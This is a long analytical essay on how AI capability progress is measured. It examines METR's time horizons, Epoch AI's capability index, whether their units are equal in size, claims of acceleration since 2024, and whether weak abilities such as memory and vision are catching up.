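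METR believes its human times are probably too long in another respect. The people it hires see each task for the first time, while an employee who knows the project could often do equivalent work faster. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

These errors are too small to cast doubt on the overall increase. Lee's figures rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of more than 1,400. The order of two neighboring models is less certain. In version 1.1, the interval for Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) overlaps considerably with the one for GPT-5 (117 to 480 minutes). Their order is somewhat more certain than the overlap suggests, because both models took the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would have raised both estimates.

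### The slope and records of the ECI

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later it reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, but Fable 5.2 came out only about two months after Astra. One large gain doesn't establish that the trend has become faster, because records come at irregular intervals and depend on when companies release their models.

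There is better evidence for an earlier change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, used it to predict later ones, and repeated this with more models added to the fit. Predicting scores left out of the fit is much harder than passing near known points.

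A pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024, was the best overall predictor of the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data support a speed-up but don't determine its shape. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion when it used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only record-setting models.

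The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Comparing slopes also assumes that an ECI point represents the same amount of capability in 2023 and 2026.

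The two trend lines roughly agree. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, the same as the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023. But the two measures are not independent, because both draw heavily on programming and often on the same models.

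### The objection to 50%

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that 50% success is a low bar. A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful to someone who checks every result, but not to a business that sends the results straight to its customers. If the curve for Opus 4.5 holds at higher success rates, the model's horizon shrinks from nearly five hours at 50% to about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%.

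The last two figures mainly show that the curve is unreliable at its far ends. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result. It does publish the 80% horizon, which has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one. If that continues, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays when models reach a given task length but doesn't change how fast that length grows. For Opus 4.5 the delay would be 3.4 doublings, or about 15 months at the version 1.1 rate for models since 2023.

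The 50% and 80% horizons don't always move together from one model to the next. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. Mythos had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4, a ratio of four, compared with eleven for Opus 4.5. With so few long tasks, much of that difference could be noise.

Marcus also denied that Mythos had "broken" METR's chart, arguing that the existing tasks left plenty of room to measure 80% success. He was right, since a 4-hour horizon is well below the 16-hour level at which METR considers its estimates unreliable. A forecaster in mid-2026 could therefore have got a steadier trend line from the 80% series, closer to what most employers need.

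### What made the line rise

A time horizon depends on both the model and its scaffold. When METR moved to new testing software for version 1.1, it ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. All of these differences were within the margin of error for the horizons, but a task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and o3 did do better in the old system. Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. The chart would rise in either case, so it isn't evidence for or against his view.

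Researchers need data from inside AI companies to find out why progress has sped up. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they had access to training and computing data, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

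Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that its comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

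The investigation also showed how much a trend can depend on which models it includes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. METR's public chart omits internal models, so it can lag behind what companies already have.

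### Tasks that METR didn't sample

METR has measured horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Across all economically valuable tasks, it expects a single model's horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in another occupation. If both horizons doubled at the same rate, the shorter one would take years to reach 16 hours.

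Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself described in 2025. A computer scores every task, which leaves less room for judgment. No task involves working or competing with anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

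Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, because models that couldn't do well-specified software tasks that take a person a day would be unlikely to manage messy projects of the same length. A rising horizon therefore removes at least one obstacle, but it doesn't show how many others remain. Naam uses records that OpenAI and Google have published of their employees' use of AI to argue that neither the level nor the pace of METR's trend applies to real research work.

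The time horizon also has no maximum that could serve as an endpoint, and its past growth can't be used to estimate one. METR considered fitting a curve that eventually levels off, but the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth. Because the data show no slowdown, tiny differences between measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Marcus compares people who extend the doubling indefinitely to parents who see a baby double its weight in four months and expect this to continue until college. He is right that the growth must slow at some point, but METR's data can't show whether that will happen at a week, a year or a century of human work.

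Forecasters can choose their own endpoint, such as 80% success on software projects that take a skilled person a month. METR's method could in principle measure progress toward it, though someone would have to build such projects and pay enough people to finish them. Even in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

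## Whether a unit of capability stays the same size

People who say that AI progress is accelerating mean that models improved more this year than last year. That comparison works only if a unit of capability is the same size everywhere on the scale. For example, comparing a rise of 14 ECI points in one year directly with an earlier rise of 6 assumes that a point near 160 represents at least roughly as much improvement as a point near 125.

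### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. The increase from 10°C to 20°C is the same as from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero is only the point where water freezes. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful. A task that takes 20 minutes is twice as long as one that takes 10.

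The scales also differ in which changes to the numbers preserve information. For ordinal numbers, any increasing function works, such as a logarithm. For interval numbers, the function must have the form y = ax + b, with a positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For ratio numbers, b must also be zero.

"Halfway" therefore needs at least an interval scale. A model that scores 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 is halfway, but squaring the scores puts it at 25 out of 100, only a quarter of the way. "Accelerating" also needs an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of two gains. "Exponential" strictly means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, which needs a true zero. In the looser sense that each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the last, an interval scale is enough.

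Suppose the best models of three successive years have time horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes. For the last row of the table below, suppose also that a model is equally likely to make an error that fails the task in each minute's worth of human work.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Pace of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | 10 | 20 | 40 | Speeding up (+10, then +20) |
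| Doublings since year 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steady (+1, then +1) |
| Chance of ruining the task, per minute | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.7% | Slowing down (−3.3 points, then −1.7) |

All three rows describe the same models and put them in the same order. Each quantity is sensible to measure, but anyone asking whether "capability" is accelerating has to say which of them, if any, capability is proportional to.

### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

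The same problem arises with real models. Recent estimates put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at 719 minutes. (METR's earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, before it corrected a mistake in its fitting method.) If minutes were units of capability, this minor update to Claude would have added 426 units, more than the 293 added by the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

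The step is log₂(719 / 293), or about 1.3 doublings. The next table compares it with the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. The ECI values are from Epoch AI.

| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Later step as a share of the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 289 | 426 | 147% |
| Doublings | 6.2 | 1.3 | 21% |
| ECI points | 23.8 | 5.0 | 21% |

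METR's formula and the ECI equation have the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in METR's formula taking the place of capability in the ECI equation. Doublings and ECI points will therefore tend to agree about the relative sizes of steps, whether or not those steps reflect equal amounts of capability, so their agreement is less reason to trust both measures than it appears.

The test results can't settle whether minutes or doublings are the better unit, because they record only which tasks each model completed. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of uninterrupted human labor that a model can replace half the time. Employers pay for labor by the hour, so minutes might be a fair unit for economic value. The case for doublings is that people's working times vary by multiples. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual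 attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If a more skilled person takes half as long on both easy and hard tasks, equal multiples of time may be a natural unit of difficulty. However, this argument is based on human workers, and the same tasks could be hard for AI models for different reasons.

Data can help answer the narrower question of how the horizon itself will grow. A straight line in minutes and a straight line in doublings can both pass exactly through the two Claude models, which came out 73 days apart. The line in minutes reaches 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work, more than four years after Opus 4.6, while the line in doublings reaches it in seven months. The record since 2019 strongly favors doublings, since the horizon has grown by a roughly constant factor. But a forecaster can accept that and still doubt that each doubling is an equal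 gain in capability.

The figure of 719 minutes is also fragile. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The change had little effect on other models' horizons. With a horizon of 9 hours, Opus 4.6 would be only 247 minutes ahead of Opus 4.5, and that gain would no longer exceed all earlier gains combined. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the estimate further, to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

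### How the ECI gets its units

The link function is the curve that turns the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. The ECI equation uses the logistic curve, which is standard in educational testing.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 27%, and a model two units above it has an expected score of 88%. A rise from 27% to 88% therefore counts as three units. That count comes from the shape of the curve, not from a separate measurement, and a different curve would give different sizes. The table below gives the sizes of other rises under four curves, with the rise from 27% to 50% set to one unit under each.

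| Link function | 27% to 50% | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 15.2 |

The Cauchy curve approaches 0% and 100% very slowly, so the last few percentage points represent a large gain in capability. METR tried it as one alternative for estimating the time horizon, because models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them.

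Checking which curve fits best can't fully solve the problem. Suppose someone replaced every model's capability C with C³ and bent each benchmark's curve to compensate. Every predicted score would stay the same, but the distances between models would change. The ECI equation rules this out only because it gives every benchmark, from science questions to programming tasks, a logistic curve that varies only in difficulty and slope. If the true shapes differ, the order of the models could still be about right, but the distances between them would be unreliable.

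The link function matters less than the last column suggests, because the four curves agree closely in the middle of the range. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 10% and 90%. As models outgrow one benchmark, harder ones replace it, and most of the information about a new model comes from tests on which it scores in the middle of the range. Changing the curve would therefore probably alter the distance between two neighboring releases more than the general shape of the trend.

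Epoch AI calls the index linear. According to its FAQ, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Under the equation, a 10-point rise always multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on a given benchmark, about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. But it doesn't follow that multiplying the odds by a fixed factor is always an equal gain in the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. A student whose score on a mathematics exam rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has made two equal gains in these units, yet few teachers would insist that the student's mathematical ability grew equally both times.

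The ECI's zero point is also arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have set them at 30 and 50. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a yearly percentage growth rate for the ECI is meaningless.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's time horizon formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Researchers can at least check this assumption. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could rise at varying rates but never fall.

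The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. So a task that takes a person half an hour is, on average, only slightly harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

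To guard against overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian held back groups of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Both versions of their model did better than a standard one on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the old and new curves are nearly the same. The finding is a good reason to distrust comparisons that involve GPT-4, but it does little to change estimates for 2026.

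It also makes human times harder to infer from AI results. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a straight line between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time it takes people, and uses the line to estimate times for tasks nobody has timed. In the flat stretch, a 3-minute task and a 25-minute task can be about equally difficult for AI, so an estimate based on difficulty could be wrong by a large factor.

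Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each model's ability without converting it to minutes. In their statistical model, a fixed increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, so ability comes closer to having a constant unit than minutes do. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, these abilities almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and did so more closely than the corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability at these tasks than of the length of task that models can complete. This supports reading equal vertical distances on the chart as roughly equal gains in ability, at least if all of METR's tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, as the statistical model assumes.

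METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. Difficulty could level off again for tasks that take between a day and a week, and models would then progress through that range quickly. It could also rise more steeply and delay them for years.

### Moving from one version of a test to the next

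Benchmark developers replace or revise their tests as models improve, so measuring a long trend requires linking them, which means using shared models or questions to put different tests on one scale. If the new test is harder by a constant amount, the distances between models stay the same. If it stretches or compresses those distances, part of any change in the trend comes from the test.

Costa checked this in his August 2026 audit, a single-author preprint covering a selected sample of 62 AI systems. He compared the logarithms of the horizons of seven systems METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1. A slope of 1 would mean that a doubling in version 1.0 was still a doubling in version 1.1. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 10 in version 1.0 would differ by a factor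 of about 16 in version 1.1. This fits the shorter doubling time that METR found when it changed versions.

Seven systems is a very small sample, and the interval only just excludes 1. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 shared systems, if the new ones were as noisy and as widely spread as these. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks shared by the two versions, about two-thirds of the new version, and concludes that the two data releases are not independent replications. A completely new set of tasks could stretch the scale more.

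Costa's other comparison shows how much the link function can matter. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with more answer options. For six models tested on both, he estimated how distances on MMLU translate to distances on MMLU-Pro.

| How Costa expressed the scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.976 |
| Normal (probit) | 1.043 |
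| Raw percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithms of the percentages | 1.984 |

Depending on the method, the gaps between models on the harder test are about the same as on the easier one, a third larger, or twice as large. The first two methods suit percentages better because they allow for the limits at 0% and 100%, but Costa points out that this alone doesn't make either of them correct. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning than MMLU, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

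Training compute could serve as an outside yardstick because a doubling of compute is well defined. Researchers could at least check whether each doubling has produced the same increase in time horizon. But only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the weights private, have no public compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems has a horizon from METR. Even with more data, compute would measure only what goes into a model, and better algorithms can change how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

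### Whether progress really sped up in 2024

The most important claim that depends on the size of the units is that progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best ECI scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after. Both the size and the date of the change were highly uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up factor was 1.3 to 3.1, and the possible dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024. A later analysis found a pace of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

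But the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. As these benchmarks enter the index, the meaning of "general capability" moves closer to reasoning.

Suppose reasoning improves by 10 points a year and factual knowledge by 2, both before and after 2024. An index of benchmarks that depend equally on the two will rise by 6 points a year. If newer benchmarks depend 90% on reasoning and 10% on knowledge, the index will start to rise by 9.2 points a year, although neither ability is improving any faster.

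Newer benchmarks also tend to separate models more sharply. By one estimate, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The ECI equation can allow for this because it estimates a slope for each benchmark, but only if all the curves have the same shape. METR's formula is more vulnerable to error because it gives each model a single slope for tasks of all lengths.

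Long tasks should separate models more sharply than short ones because a model has to get more steps right. Suppose a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, which roughly doubles its odds. On a task with 20 consecutive steps, its success rate rises from 12% to 36%, which quadruples its odds. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks with 162 mostly longer ones. If models improved steadily, their measured progress could be slow while they were mastering the short tasks and then speed up once their scores depended more on the longer ones. The time horizon and the ECI would both start rising faster at around the same time, so their agreement would not be independent evidence of acceleration.

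Several checks by Epoch AI address some of this. It filled in values between releases and compared the trends day by day, to test whether more frequent releases only looked like faster progress. The speed-up remained, so the timing of releases is probably not the cause. Progress also sped up on its index of mathematics benchmarks, in which each question has its own slope, and a shift from knowledge tests to mathematics tests can't explain that. But only one of the main benchmarks in this index, MATH Level 5, is from before 2024, so the index also moves from older, easier questions to newer, harder ones.

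WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, was the only measure that showed no acceleration. This would be expected if the acceleration on the other measures came from changes in the tests, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers hadn't focused their training on WeirdML's conditions. There is too little early data to tell which explanation is right.

Changes in the tests are unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. In the invented example, the index could never rise by more than 10 points a year, because that was the pace of the faster ability. A changing mix of benchmarks could raise the pace from 6 points a year to 14 by itself only if some ability that the newer benchmarks favor was already improving by 14 points a year before 2024. That could have gone unnoticed, since early models scored close to zero on hard reasoning tests, but it is a strong assumption.

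Models released at about the same time provide further evidence, because the tests can't have changed between them. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out six days after Gemini 2.0 Flash, which then had the highest ECI of any non-reasoning model. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and Gemini at 135.2, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. At 6 points a year, that gap would have taken 15 months to close. The gap's exact size depends on how much of the index tests reasoning, but it is strong evidence of a sudden advance in reasoning.

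It is less certain that capability in general sped up. Someone who thinks reasoning matters more as AI takes on harder work could argue that the newer benchmarks are better tests and that the index should reflect them. Refitting the ECI using only benchmarks from before 2024 would help check whether the newer tests caused the bend. If the bend remained, they could not have caused it. If it disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the best models are close to full marks on many older benchmarks and a real acceleration might not show up.

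## Whether lagging abilities catch up

If models are approaching general intelligence, their weak abilities have to improve as well as their strong ones. Economists studying whether poor countries are catching up with rich ones ask both whether the poor ones grow faster on average and whether the spread of incomes is narrowing. The answers can differ, because most poor countries may grow quickly while a few stagnate. Similarly, most of a model's weak abilities may improve quickly while a few barely improve.

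### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each of ten broad abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The points for each broad ability are split among narrower ones. Visual processing, for example, has 4 points for perceiving images, 3 for generating them, 2 for reasoning about them and 1 for scanning a complex scene.

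| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
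| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

(Fourati's calculation used 58 for GPT-5, one point more than this table.) GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, long-term memory storage, vision and hearing. By GPT-5 those four had gained 4.3 points on average, against 2.2 for the other six, partly because an ability that starts at 8 can't gain more than 2. The scores still became more spread out, with the standard deviation across the ten abilities rising from 2.7 to 3.1 and the gap between best and worst rising from 8 points to the full 10. Long-term memory storage accounts for the wider spread, since the standard deviation of the other nine hardly changed.

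Memory storage is the ability to learn something new and remember it later. The tests include recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user discussed with the model that week. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long context windows, which let a model read a whole codebase at once, hide the weakness without fixing it. They expect this workaround to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

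Hendrycks and colleagues published totals for only these two models, released 29 months apart. A straight line through the totals reaches 100 in early 2029. A straight line through the memory storage scores stays at zero, and a model with full marks on everything else would total 90. They warn that such a model would in effect have amnesia, and they recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total.

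The total also depends on choices that the theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that people proposing the score can't revise the theory's list of abilities, but can choose the weights, the rule for combining the abilities and the conditions of the memory tests. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44. The memory conditions could matter even more to a forecast. A system that saves notes to a file and reads them the next day might pass many of the storage tests, and a grader would have to decide whether that counts. That decision could change the total by up to 10 points without any change to the model.

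### Better memory for facts, and poor eyesight

GPT-5 also got no credit for avoiding hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. OpenAI's models have since improved at this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own tests gave 12.2% and 4.2%. (OpenAI briefly changed the second figure to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back.) The tests are very different, but the rate fell by almost half in Artificial Analysis's and by two-thirds in OpenAI's.

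Vision has improved too, from a very low level. In January 2026 METR noted that models' time horizons were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because of poor perception. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years of progress at the version 1.1 rate for models since 2023. If both horizons keep doubling at that rate, the one for visual computer use will stay 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software, but it will reach any given task length about two years later. For a forecast with a fixed target, the gap doesn't have to close as long as each ability eventually reaches the required level.

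Newer models still misread images. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on spatial puzzles styled after CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Across all the models, 57% of failures came from misreading the screenshot, most often by misjudging depth, and only 7% came from errors in acting on the screen. Even on puzzles that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, which seem to test reasoning, perception errors caused 35 of 63 failures. Perception errors also account for 39 of the 56 additional failures by Gemini, so Astra's lead comes mostly from better perception.

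Haznitrama and colleagues found much the same in their search game. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text only repeated information already in the pictures. People did about equally well either way. GPT-5 could evidently do the reasoning, but difficulty getting the information out of the image held it back. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on 21 kinds of visual task that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

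### Three versions of ARC

Chollet's ARC tests have repeatedly exposed a weakness that models then overcame. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The third replaces these puzzles with unfamiliar games.

| Version | Task | Early result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from static grids | About 5% | Above 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
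| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Infer and combine several rules | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 91% (winner of the 2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn a game without instructions | Below 1% | 62.7% under standard rules (GPT-6 Astra), 100% with the developer's settings (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the contest results and the 100%, and *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) reports the GPT-5.6 Sol score. Models took about five years to get most of the way through the first version of the test. The second version lasted less than a year and a half, and the third about six months. Anyone who cited one of these versions as proof of a permanent limit was wrong, and this became clear faster with each version.

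It is unclear whether all three versions of ARC-AGI test the same ability. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two as measuring "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to interactive environments. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both older versions but only 7.8% on the third. That gap alone doesn't prove that the third tests a different ability, since it may be a harder test of the same one.

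Better evidence comes from OpenAI's change to the test conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarize older parts of the game, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, above Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra also did much better when it could keep its reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 therefore also measures how well a system keeps track of a long game, which hardly matters in a single static puzzle. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software written for the test.

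A high score on one version of ARC-AGI can also come from a narrow skill. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. Training and answering together took just over four hours on one graphics chip. The model solved about 76% of the first version's public test puzzles but only 17% of the second version's. Similarly, on the third version, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game using software built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

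The third version's scoring rule makes it difficult to join the three records into one line. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level's score is

score = min(1, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model takes and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. So the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mean it solved 7.8% of the games. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the human would get the same score. Squaring also exaggerates the suddenness of the rise. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.43%, 7.8% and 62.7% under the standard rules, and the square roots of those scores are 7%, 28% and 79%. That is still extremely fast for models released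 within about half a year.

Astra's efficiency at ARC-AGI-3 games is a clear case of a lagging ability catching up. By September, it was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

But Astra's other abilities didn't all rise with it. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its ranking dropped on a test of tasks from 44 occupations, and it did worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Its score on Epoch AI's index was a record at the time, so the composite measures differ on how much it improved overall. Still, a model can close a very large gap on one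 ability while getting worse at others, which a single general factor wouldn't predict.

### Right once and right every time

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes an exam of 544 elementary text and image questions that cover 20 basic capabilities. One question shows a photograph of a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Kelly and colleagues, who developed the exam, started from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail at everyday questions.

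In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. If a model always failed the same few questions and always got the others right, asking again would not have lowered its score. The drop is about what five independent tries with a 97% chance each would produce, since 0.97⁵ is 0.86. Most of the failures therefore come from questions the models can answer but sometimes don't.

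Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Haznitrama and colleagues also found unreliable vision in an older model. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easy image version of their search game, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

Google says models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release, so the lagging abilities it tests are improving. Google is also asking the public to send in everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. That's a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the exam useless for judging whether they are running out. If Google keeps adding only questions that models fail, scores could stay below 100% even when such questions have become very rare. A forecaster would want to know how many everyday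 questions people had to try before they found one that models got wrong.

### Judgment, and answers a computer can check

METR's November 2026 update of its time horizons also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America describes two of them, citing MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

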